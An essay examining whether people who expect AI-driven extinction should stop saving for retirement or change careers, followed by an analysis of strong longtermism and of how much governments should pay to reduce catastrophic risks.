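Yampolskiy says that a 99.9% risk still leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that he would rather not be poor if humanity survives. The argument is weak in this form, because money that helps in only one case out of a thousand has to be a thousand times as useful in that case to be worth setting aside. But he doesn't need to survive a century to enjoy a pension. If the risk is the same each year, his estimate gives humanity about a 25% chance of lasting another twenty years. His figure also assumes that humanity doesn't change course. If he thinks it might, his overall estimate of the chance of survival must be higher. He is also well off enough to make the maximum contribution without much sacrifice.

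Gleave expects that superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs, so he wants savings to live on if he can't earn. He holds about half his portfolio in global index funds and also has large investments in companies that supply computing power and memory chips for AI. If AI turns out to matter less than he thinks, he will lose money but have many working years to earn it back. Mowshowitz, who saves partly for his own and his family's security, has also invested based on his view of AI, and says those investments have done well. Both men have let their beliefs about AI affect their finances without shortening their plans.

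Kirsch understands why some researchers have stopped saving but wouldn't recommend it, because the future is very uncertain and people can still influence it. That influence is a reason to keep saving only if a person's estimate of the risk doesn't already include it. Someone whose 50% estimate already allows for the chance that governments will act can't raise her odds by counting that chance again. Kirsch's own forecast doesn't include it, because he predicts disaster only if governments and companies fail to take precautions.

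Soares's decision to stop contributing to a 401(k) is a less useful example than it first appears. He and Yudkowsky write that their investments would support them even if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age, so whether they contribute "isn't very informative". Soares also stopped about ten years ago, so his 2026 forecast for the following decade cannot be the reason. His career shows his belief in the danger more clearly. In 2014 he left the technology industry to work on the problem for a third of his previous salary. Krueger has similarly turned down the large financial rewards of working at technology companies.

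These six show that well-informed people who believe the risk is high may still save or may choose not to, but not how common either choice is. Business Insider chose them, perhaps because their answers varied, and warned that they don't necessarily represent the field and that readers shouldn't take their choices as advice. None of them is known to be short of money. For the thirty-year-old, a pension payment might mean a smaller flat or a postponed holiday, and she can't learn much about that trade-off from people who could retire tomorrow. Seven personal finance and AI experts told Business Insider in January that people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy.

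Other people have stopped saving for retirement even though they don't expect to die. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023, when he was in his late twenties, he told the American radio programme Marketplace that he thought the longer-term chance of a catastrophe was substantial and that he wanted his money to be accessible. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* explains that he had armed conflict and similar disasters in mind. Hendrycks was therefore preparing to live through a catastrophe, nearly the opposite of what Soares expects.

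A reader's reply to the forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* weakens Hendrycks's reason. Americans can withdraw money from a retirement account in an emergency and pay the tax later, although they usually owe an extra 10% if they are under 59 and a half. The accounts also give more protection than ordinary savings against bankruptcy and, for a 401(k), lawsuits. Hendrycks's reason is stronger in Britain, where most people can't withdraw from a private pension before 55.

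Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave another reason not to save for retirement in January 2026. Mint reports that he expects AI and robots to make everyone so rich that retirement savings become "irrelevant". Someone without a pension could therefore be expecting extinction, war or unlimited wealth, while someone like Gleave may have saved a lot because he takes AI so seriously. Bloom's question is useful for making people think about their plans, but it is a poor test of whether they are sincere.

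### The comparison with a terminal diagnosis

Joshua Clymer, who left Columbia University during his degree to work at the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace that he felt as if a doctor had given him a diagnosis. If it was true, he wanted to be kind to people, go home and hug his parents. Matthew Gray, a board member of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has multiple sclerosis and counts AI as his third terminal condition, after that and ageing. He doesn't worry much about the later stages of the disease because he is fairly sure that "the robots will kill me first". *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* quotes Gray and argues that people who expect doom face the oldest problem there is, living with the prospect of death.

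The comparison is persuasive because nobody criticises a dying woman for leaving her job to see her family, or tells her to save for retirement. Several people describe similar changes in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a discussion from about 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. One, who saw a decent chance of being dead within ten years, had got back together with a long-term partner. Another had asked out the people they had crushes on. A third had made large sacrifices in their twenties to retire early, and now spent more of the money.

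These sound like good decisions, but most of them would have been good even without any danger from AI. People with a change to report were probably the most likely to answer. In 2022, none of them could know whether they would later regret their decisions.

A patient with a terminal illness usually knows roughly when she will die and usually cannot prevent it, while someone who fears extinction has much less idea of the date. A 50% risk of extinction over ten years is more like a disease that kills half its patients within a decade and leaves many of the others cured. A sensible patient with that disease might write a will and take a long trip sooner than planned, but she would be rash to empty her pension.

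The comparison also fails because humanity can still prevent the catastrophe, though this makes less difference to one person's private plans than it seems. Suppose the thirty-year-old's entire career would reduce extinction risk by one in a million. Her own chance of survival would improve by the same amount, which is roughly the risk of dying on a drive of one or two hundred miles. When she plans her pension, the danger is almost as far outside her control as an incurable illness. The post that CyrilB read was therefore wrong to say that self-preservation is enough. Her strongest reason to do the work is the moral one that everyone else alive would get the same reduction in risk.

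People also go wrong when they take the diagnosis too literally. One person in the LessWrong discussion had stopped caring about the risk of dying from Covid-19 or in a car. Even if the risk of extinction were a steady 50% a decade, humanity would last another fourteen years on average. A thirty-year-old who died in a crash would lose most of those years, compared with about fifty if there were no extinction risk, so she has reason to worry less about cars but still has plenty to lose. Another commenter thought everyone would soon be dead, saw no point in planning for retirement and found it relaxing not to care about long-term politics. This amounts to giving up, which Soares rejects.

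A young doctor in India gave the most carefully considered account. He thought he would probably be dead by his forties, because he expected advanced AI either to fix everything or to kill everyone, and he didn't think he could do much to change the outcome. He therefore planned for the less likely case in which progress was slow and machines took people's jobs for years. He was careful with money, hoped to emigrate to a richer country and still intended to marry. He shortened his plans only where a long wait would have made them pointless, so he had ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years.

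### Starting before the danger arrives

Clymer also left university because he wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help to prevent a catastrophe, and he thought AI would probably replace most jobs within two decades anyway. Training is no help if it ends too late to prevent the catastrophe. If the danger is close, people should be willing to give up some training, and perhaps some savings, to act sooner.

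The size of this effect depends on when the danger is likely to arrive. Suppose a student can start work on the problem now or first finish a degree that takes two years. At a steady risk of 50% per decade, the catastrophe has a 13% chance of coming before she graduates. If it doesn't, she faces the same risk from then on as she would have faced today. The degree therefore has to make her later work about 15% more valuable to be worth the delay. With no risk and a forty-year career, it would have to add just over 5%. At a 50% risk per decade, seven years of training would have to make her work 62% more valuable, and ten years would have to double its value.

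So even a very high risk doesn't by itself justify dropping out, because two years of good training could easily make someone 15% better at a difficult job. The case for dropping out is much stronger if the danger is both near and concentrated in a short period. If the student knew that everything would be decided in exactly five years, the degree would leave her three years of work instead of five, and each of those three would have to be 67% more valuable to make up for the two lost years.

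Early work can have a further advantage, because one extra person makes more difference in a small field. Soares says he changed careers in 2014 partly because few other people were working on the problem. But someone who started then had to guess what dangerous AI would look like, since the language models that researchers now test did not exist. A person who joins in 2026 can study real systems, though she has less time and the field is larger.

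The same reasoning applies to money. A donation to prevent extinction has to arrive in time, so a donor who expects the danger within ten years has a reason to give soon. That reason is weaker if others have already paid for the best work. The Indian doctor had dropped his plans to donate because he thought the billions already going into the field made his contribution unimportant. The argument also applies only to giving, so it supports the thirty-year-old emptying her pension to fund a safety group but not to travel around the world.

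### When nobody knows the date

The people who follow AI most closely disagree about when the most dangerous systems will arrive. In November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought together the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI will improve so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts the same chance at around 20%, and his median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed society needs a serious plan in either case. These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and extinction might follow years later or never.

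With so much uncertainty, someone can say the risk is high and still make many normal choices without contradicting herself. Suppose the thirty-year-old believes there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone, with the risk spread evenly over the next fifty years. She should then think humanity has an 87% chance of lasting ten years and a 66% chance of lasting thirty. If Bloom asked about her pension, she could say that it will probably be useful. Even if the whole 50% fell within the next decade, she would still have about an even chance of needing it. This reply is much weaker for Bloom's professor, who put the risk at 99% within about ten years.

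One participant in the LessWrong discussion turned this into a rule for someone who thinks transformative AI is most likely 20 years away but could be anywhere from 10 to 200. She probably shouldn't do anything very unusual, but she should watch for strong signs that it is only 5 to 10 years away, and then switch her savings from long-term growth to the short and medium term. Another participant replied that hardly anyone still made a convincing case that it would take more than a hundred years. That reply has become stronger since, and even Erdil, the more cautious of Patel's guests, sees a one in five chance of a drastic change within a little over two years.

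Elmore thinks that people pay too much attention to such forecasts. In *Enough about AI timelines*, she argues that most changes in the expected date should not affect anyone who has a strong plan, and that a plan which depends on every small update is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Her example is her own campaign for a pause in AI development, which makes sense whether the danger is three years away or fifteen. Private plans differ more in how closely they should follow the forecasts. The thirty-year-old can easily change her pension payments every few months, so she can adjust them as the forecasts change. Leaving a degree or a profession is much harder to undo, so she should want stronger evidence for doing that than one alarming month of news.

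The rule about waiting for strong signs is hard to apply. When another participant asked what would count as a strong sign, the person who proposed the rule admitted to having no great indicators, and pointed out that machines were still far behind people at jobs like cooking and warehouse work. Someone who follows the rule without deciding in advance what would make her switch can always find a task that AI still does badly, and may keep planning for a distant future long after her own beliefs stop supporting it.

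## The case that the far future outweighs present wellbeing

If the thirty-year-old gives $2,000 a year for bednets that protect families from malaria, she can expect to save about one life every two years. Strong longtermists think she could do far more good by using the money to make extinction less likely, even though her gift will almost certainly make no difference. If it did prevent extinction, it would save everyone alive today and allow all the people who might come after them to exist. Strong longtermists give those later people most of the weight because there could be so many of them.

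### Time, extinction and numbers

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it ethically indefensible to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones merely because they come later, and he blamed the practice on weak imagination. He was rejecting only this pure time preference, so someone who agrees with him can still discount for the risk of extinction, or because later people will be richer.

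Mogensen (2020) calculates in *Moral demands and the far future* that, with a pure time preference of 1% a year, sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about as much as preventing four quadrillion deaths in 5,000 years' time. Most moral philosophers agree with Ramsey in rejecting pure time preference. Economists are more divided. Mogensen cites a survey of two hundred who had published on discounting, in which 38% accepted Ramsey's view.

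At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone (recounted by Jim Holt in The New York Review of Books, 2021). He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With today's population, the first war would kill about eight billion people, and the second would kill only about 80 million more. Parfit's judgement therefore depends on counting the whole future that humanity would lose, as well as the deaths.

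In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, considered how large that loss could be. If humanity settled other star systems, the people who could live there would vastly outnumber everyone who has lived so far. Every year of delay wastes energy that could have supported some of them, but Bostrom argued that total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, should care much more about reaching that future safely than about reaching it soon. An interstellar civilisation could last for billions of years, so raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

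### A worked example

The argument does not depend on space travel. For its most cautious estimate, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. Ten billion lives in each of those 10,000 centuries would make 10^14, or 100 trillion, future lives.

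Now suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction this century by one in a million, for example from 10% to 9.9999%. The expected gain is

10^14 × 10^−6 = 10^8

or 100 million lives. At $4,000 for each life that bednets save, saving that many people would cost $400 billion. (Writers on this subject often discuss a cut of one millionth of one percentage point, which is a hundred times smaller and would be worth a million lives on the same estimate.)

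The multiplication is easy, but the result needs all of these assumptions:

- If humanity avoids extinction this century, it will have 10^14 more lives on average, even allowing for later dangers. This requires extinction risk to become very low, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts.
- The programme prevents a catastrophe instead of postponing it, and does not raise some other risk by as much.
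- Future lives will be good on average.
- Creating a good life is worth as much as saving one. People who hold a person-affecting view reject this.
- A life is worth the same whenever somebody lives it.
- The value of lives adds up without limit, so 100 million lives matter 100 million times as much as one.
- A one-in-a-million chance of 10^14 lives is worth as much as 10^8 lives for certain.

Even some people who reject the assumption that wellbeing adds up across people may have to accept that the far future outweighs present wellbeing. Average utilitarians judge an outcome by average wellbeing, so they don't think a larger population is better in itself. Suppose ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1 each. An average utilitarian would rather raise them all to 2 than create any number of extra people at 1.5. But Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*,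 point out that the average also has to include everyone the choice doesn't affect, such as past people and perhaps animals. If there are 10^15 of these others, with an average wellbeing of zero, raising the ten billion to 2 lifts the overall average by about 0.00001. Adding 10^14 people at 1.5 lifts it by about 0.14. This reply requires average utilitarians to count an enormous number of animals, and to believe that those animals are worse off than future people will be, because adding people who are worse off than the animals would lower the average.

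### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

Greaves and MacAskill first circulated their case in 2019, revised it in 2021, and have since published it as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). They define strong longtermism as the view that what matters most about our present actions is their effect on the far future, which they take to start about a hundred years from now. They defend this view for choosing a career and for spending money that could go to any cause. They argue that in these decisions the best options overall are also among the best for the far future, and do much more good there than in the next century. They do not claim that people can do only a little good in the next century.

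Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of actions often fade. Whether someone gives to a museum or a hospital in 2026, for example, may make no predictable difference to anyone in 3026. But they think extinction is different because it is permanent, while humanity could last for a very long time if it survives. An action that makes survival slightly more likely can therefore have an effect that lasts as long as humanity does.

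They say the same about a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent, or a takeover by AI systems with bad goals. In either case, the future might contain a huge number of people or conscious machines, and what people do now could affect how well those lives go. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people could accept this version of the argument, but it would give her a reason to oppose permanent tyranny, not necessarily extinction.

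Greaves and MacAskill compare spending to reduce three dangers with spending on bednets. Their main estimate of the number of future lives is 10^24, but they also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a very cautious one of 10^14.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | If 10^14 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
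| Making AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets, counting only the near future | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the most cautious estimate, bednets are much more cost-effective than asteroid detection and slightly more cost-effective than pandemic spending. AI safety does about 4,000 times better than bednets, but Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. The 0.1% figure is far below the median estimate of 10% that AI researchers gave AI Impacts. The 1% figure is a guess, made when the only major foundation focused on the problem was spending less than $30 million a year. Much more money has arrived since, so the next billion would probably achieve less.

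One rough guess is that spending $1 billion to prevent an AI catastrophe would cut the risk by one in 100,000. Even if that guess is far too high, the same figures imply that this spending would do more good than spending $1 billion on bednets, as long as it cut the risk by more than one in 400 million.

A programme could also make things worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently. If AI safety work has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if it always helped. It would still be 400 times better than bednets. Doubts about whether the work helps can cancel this advantage only if help and harm are almost perfectly balanced, or if people know so little about the odds that they can't trust such calculations.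 Greaves and MacAskill list this cluelessness, along with the cost-effectiveness figures, among the weakest points in their case.

### Humanity as a young person

Ord and MacAskill both compare humanity to a young person with most of her life ahead. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord notes that our species is about 200,000 years old and that a typical species lasts around a million. If those million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would be sixteen, just old enough to get into serious trouble. Greaves and MacAskill describe humanity as an imprudent teenager. When a teenager decides what to study and how hard to work, the effect on her next sixty years matters far more than her enjoyment of the next few months. The writer Jonathan Schell made a similar comparison in 1982, when he called human self-destruction "a death in the cradle".

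Comparing humanity to a teenager shows how much we could lose through a single mistake. A teenager who dies in a stupid stunt loses her whole adult life. The comparison also suggests that humanity, like many teenagers, may think too little about a future it finds hard to imagine.

The comparison between humanity and a teenager is much less convincing as a reason for making sacrifices. A teenager who stays in to study will have the better job at forty herself, but if people today give something up for the sake of the year 5000, somebody else gets the benefit. A sixteen-year-old might sensibly accept a miserable weekend in return for a better sixty-four years. On Ord's scale, though, a little over two days in the life of the species is an entire eighty-year human life, so the equivalent sacrifice would last a person's whole life.

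The comparison also treats humanity as a single person who can lose her future. When a teenager dies, she loses the years she would have had. If humanity died out tomorrow, everyone alive would lose their remaining years too, but the people who would have come later would never exist, so they would lose nothing. The comparison therefore cannot help to settle whether their absence is bad, which is what Parfit and his critics disagree about.

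Morality often calls for sacrifices that nobody repays. Someone who ruins her shoes pulling a child out of a pond does not expect the child to replace them. The argument for strong longtermism can therefore survive without the comparison to a thirty-year-old saving for her own old age, but it needs a moral reason to help others, because prudence gives her no reason to save for people in the fourth millennium. Nearly all the benefit of preventing extinction would also go to other people, and most of us think there is a limit to what we have to give up for others.

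### What people would have to give up

Ramsey himself wrote that the rate of saving his theory recommended was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest".

Mogensen goes through a simple version of the calculation. Each generation inherits some wealth, spends part of it and invests the rest at a yearly return r. Humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard δ. A third number, η, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. When η is 1, a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. The best share of income to save is then approximately

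s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

With a return of 4%, a hazard of 0.1% and η of 1, people should save 97.5% of their income. A higher hazard lowers this share, because later generations are less likely to exist. The share falls to 75% with a hazard of 1% a year, and to zero with a hazard of 4%. The model leaves out economic growth that would happen without any saving, and more realistic versions give lower savings rates. Even so, a version by the economist James Mirrlees required people to save up to half of their net income.

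Many economists avoid such results by adding a pure time preference, which leads to the comparison with four quadrillion deaths. Others raise η because they expect later generations to be richer and need the money less. If η is 2, the formula gives 49%. But the same change increases what rich people owe the poor today. A person who spends $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1% fall in the spending of someone who lives on $360.

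Parfit thought it more reasonable to limit how much anyone has to sacrifice for future generations than to place less value on the future. This seems right, since someone can believe that a stranger's life matters as much as her own and still deny that she has to die for him.

It is harder to say where the limit lies. One popular proposal allows each person to give extra weight to her own interests. Mogensen tests it with an estimate of 10^16 future lives, which makes cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point worth 100 million lives. The proposal would let the thirty-year-old refuse to die for that cut only if she could count her life for at least as much as those of 100 million strangers. With that much weight on her own life, she could refuse to take a one-in-a-million risk of death to save ninety people for certain, and hardly anyone would accept that.

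Another proposal is that nobody has to do more than her fair share. This limit makes a big difference for global poverty, because generous people face heavy demands mainly when others who could help do nothing. Mogensen points out that it makes no difference in Ramsey's model, which already assumes that everyone does what they should. If later generations were going to waste the savings or take reckless risks, people today would have less reason to sacrifice for the far future.

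A fixed cap would avoid both problems, but any plausible limit has to rise with the stakes to some extent, and strong longtermists think the stakes are enormous. Members of Giving What We Can, which Ord helped to found, pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income, and someone could treat that as all that morality requires. But if she had already given her tenth and another $100 would certainly prevent extinction, it would be absurd to say that she had done enough. Mogensen finds utilitarianism less plausible because of its demands about the far future, though he expects others to disagree.

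Greaves and MacAskill want their conclusion to hold for people who aren't utilitarians. They argue that when a great deal is at stake, people lose some of their freedom to put themselves first. In wartime, for example, a country can ask people to give up luxuries and even risk their lives. They do not think this would justify atrocities, because rules against serious wrongs are much harder to override than a preference for comfort. They leave open whether there is a limit to the sacrifice that morality can require, but think that rich societies, and most people in them, are nowhere near it.

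In practice, the demands may be modest because good projects would soon run out. Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent less than 0.001% of its income on preventing technological self-destruction, under 1% of what it spent on ice cream. He thought that raising this spending to the level of ice cream spending would go a long way. Greaves and MacAskill are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) also note that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices, and concerns the value of doing a little more about them now.

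This reassurance conflicts with another part of Greaves and MacAskill's argument. They suggest, in answer to people who doubt that anything useful can be done for the far future, that a society could invest its money until a good opportunity appears. An investment fund can absorb any amount, so a shortage of good projects would no longer limit how much people should set aside. The suggestion is least attractive to someone who expects extinction soon. If the risk of extinction is 50% a decade, it is 6.7% a year, which nearly cancels the 7% a year that risky investments earned between 1870 and 2015.

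Strong longtermists can also limit their view to resources that people have already set aside for doing good. Greaves and MacAskill think their case is clearest here, since someone who moves a donation from one charity to another gives up little or nothing. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) say in *The moral case for long-term thinking* that people are morally required to help the long-term future because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. On this view, the thirty-year-old should send her $2,000 to a group that reduces existential risk, and can keep paying into her pension.

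This costs her nothing extra, but over ten years her donations would have bought enough bednets to save about five lives. Mogensen objects that utilitarianism in general likewise imposes heavy burdens on people in extreme poverty when it tells those who could help them to do something else. Limiting strong longtermism to charitable budgets therefore answers the worry that it asks too much of donors, but does nothing for the people those donors would otherwise have helped.

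### Very small chances

Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always recommends gambles like this when the prize is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

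Defenders of fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a certain smaller one, reply with a result by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. A person who is certain to receive a benefit is offered a slightly smaller chance of a vastly greater one. This looks like a good exchange, but after enough of them the person has only a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The only consistent way to avoid this is to refuse at least one exchange because the odds fall very slightly, however much larger the benefit becomes. People who reject fanaticism therefore have to accept something strange, but the result doesn't show that this is worse than letting a thousand people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous benefit. Many people would rather refuse one exchange.

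Greaves and MacAskill also reply that a society's chances of success are not that small. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Cyclists wear helmets against risks of around one in a million, which nobody considers fanatical. This is a good reply for governments, and it might also apply to the thirty-year-old's career if she found a job in which she could reduce the risk by one in a million. But it doesn't apply to her yearly donation, which on the same estimate has a one in 50 billion chance of averting a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case is less clear for individuals, though they suspect that people's intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable. She could also think of her gift as part of what thousands of donors do together, just as people vote without expecting to decide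 the election.

Tiny probabilities can also affect the estimated size of the future. The estimate of 10^24 lives depends on the chance that humanity will settle space or create conscious digital minds. Even the estimate of 10^18 is what someone would get by giving settlement of the solar system a one-in-a-billion chance and ruling out anything bigger. Someone who ignores chances that small has to use 10^14 lives, and on that estimate only the guess about AI beats bednets. Greaves and MacAskill think giving space settlement such a low chance would be overconfident. They ask whether a person who looked into the future and saw people living around many stars would be as surprised as if she had won the lottery. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reach their larger estimates without relying on any very small probability about the size of the future.

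### Special ties

Most parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and few people think they are wrong to do so. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, uses such ties to argue against strong longtermism. He proposes that each person should add up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how closely they are connected to her through things like shared history, memories and values. A stranger would still count, but much less than her own daughter. Hendrycks thinks this connection weakens over time because each generation loses some of what the last one knew and valued. He concludes that people have strong reasons to care about their grandchildren's world, but that those who live a million years from now will be "moral strangers". He objects to the claim, in the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, that short-run effects were "little more than tie-breakers".

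Even if it is reasonable to favour people we are close to, Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable partiality towards people alive today is probably too weak to outweigh the benefits to future people. On the cautious estimate for AI, bednets would do more good than reducing AI risk only if a future person counted for less than 1/4,000 as much as a present one.

Hendrycks's discount, however, grows with time. If connection halved with every generation, all later generations together would count for about as much as the present one, and the far future would count for almost nothing. But a steady decline like this has the same effect as a pure time preference, so it leads to the same absurd comparisons between one small risk today and quadrillions of deaths later. Hendrycks bases the decline on a theorem that information about an original cannot increase as people or machines pass it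 along. The theorem doesn't give a rate at which the information disappears, so it cannot show that people in the year 3000 count for very little.

The theory has another strange consequence. Hendrycks divides the credit for anything people have in common among everyone who shares it, so a stranger with no distinctive tie to the thirty-year-old would matter about half as much to her if the population doubled, even if he were in just as much pain.

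Special ties are also a weak reason to buy bednets. The thirty-year-old may have no closer tie to a child in Malawi than to one who will live on her own street in 2150. If closeness is what counts, perhaps she should spend the money on her family and neighbours. To justify giving priority to everyone alive today, critics of strong longtermism have to explain why living at the same time matters so much.

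Some critics think that small benefits to a huge number of people cannot outweigh one person's claim to stay alive. In the worked example, each possible future person gains only a one-in-a-million chance of existing. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would have excused a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, since one extra soldier made almost no difference to anyone else's prospects. They concede that their examples do not involve passing up a chance to save many identified people. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill have not shown these critics to be mistaken.

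In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that people who will probably exist already have rights, so we would wrong them by ruining the climate of the year 4000 for trivial benefits. But he thinks the rights of people alive today are stronger, other things being equal. He therefore rejects strong longtermism and accepts the weaker view that the long-term future is a key moral priority.

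His account suits climate change better than extinction, because it gives future people these rights only if they are sufficiently likely to exist. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have less than a 3% chance of lasting another 2,000 years. People who would live then might therefore have no rights today, and their claim that anyone should prevent extinction would weaken as the danger grew.

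## The case from the interests of people alive today

Extinction would kill about eight billion people who are already alive, and someone can want to prevent that without caring about the distant future. Scott Alexander's blog post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) made this point to readers who usually defended work on AI risk by appealing to future generations. The post cited a forecast that gave transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such AI went wrong, it could kill his readers and everyone they knew, so they had reason to work on the risk even if they didn't think people in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do.

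Alexander's point is most useful to people who hold a person-affecting view. They think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss in itself. Their view excludes nearly all the value in the strong longtermist's calculation, so the case for reducing existential risk has to rest on the lives of people who already exist.

Whether the interests of people alive today justify spending on existential risk depends on how much that spending reduces the risk. Alexander calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for $30 million. He thinks $30 million could reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill's rough guess for AI safety is less favourable. If $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, it saves about 80,000 living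 people on average, at roughly $12,000 each, which is three times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill wrote that a sane world would do far more about these risks even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he called the agreement between the two groups "fragile". If AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might lose interest. Others might decide that AI was likely to go well, see how much it could do for them and want it sooner. He compared this to trying to spare animals by telling people to eat less meat for their health. They may swap beef for chicken, which kills more animals because a chicken provides far less meat than a cow.

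One possible reply to MacAskill's worry is that people often do the right thing for short-term reasons. According to a summary of *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making*, Lundgren and Kudlek (2024) point out that nobody had to think about the far future to see that slavery should end, and they say the same about existential risk.

### What a country should pay

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer would die that year. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs and what people spend on safety products such as smoke alarms.

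The United States has about 340 million people. If a programme cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent 340,000 American deaths on average. Valuing each prevented death at $10 million makes the programme worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person. That value per death is slightly low by official standards. The US Department of Transportation's main value for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, and two other federal agencies used about $12 million. At $11.8 million, the programme would be worth $4 trillion. These estimates exclude people in other countries and anyone who might live later.

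The example leaves open what such a programme would cost and whether anyone knows how to run one. The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley try to answer both questions in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the same book as Greaves and MacAskill's. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, into a total of at least 17%. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% a decade. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

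They list measures that the US government could take, such as better protective equipment, vaccines for the most dangerous families of virus, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then choose cautious numbers:

- The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe that kills five billion would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The cut therefore saves 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million people, or about 181,500 American lives.
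- At the lowest official value of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays everything now and gets the benefit only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The measures pass the test, and about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

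The size of the cut in risk is the least well supported number. They defend a cut of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This explains the claim but isn't evidence for it. Their cautious numbers leave little room for error, since the measures stop being worthwhile for living Americans if the cut is below about 0.08 points. Their realistic numbers leave much more room, but a cut of 0.5 points would remove over a quarter of the whole decade's risk.

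The result also depends on how lives are valued. In a footnote, they value a year of healthy life at $100,000 instead of valuing whole lives. The benefit then falls to $412 billion, of which living Americans would get about $330 billion, less than the $400 billion limit on the cost. Timing matters too, because of the 7% discount rate. The same reduction in risk would be worth only $167 billion if it arrived after thirty years instead of ten.

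The case for the pandemic measures is less speculative. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in total. If the country can lower the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points, it should be willing to pay up to $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. Pandemics of that size have happened about once a century, so this argument doesn't depend on forecasting something that has never happened. Over 90% of their itemised budget goes to biological threats. At most $10 billion goes to AI, although AI accounts for more than half of their initial estimate of the risk. The budget is therefore little guide to how much a government could usefully spend on AI safety.

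### The price of a year of life

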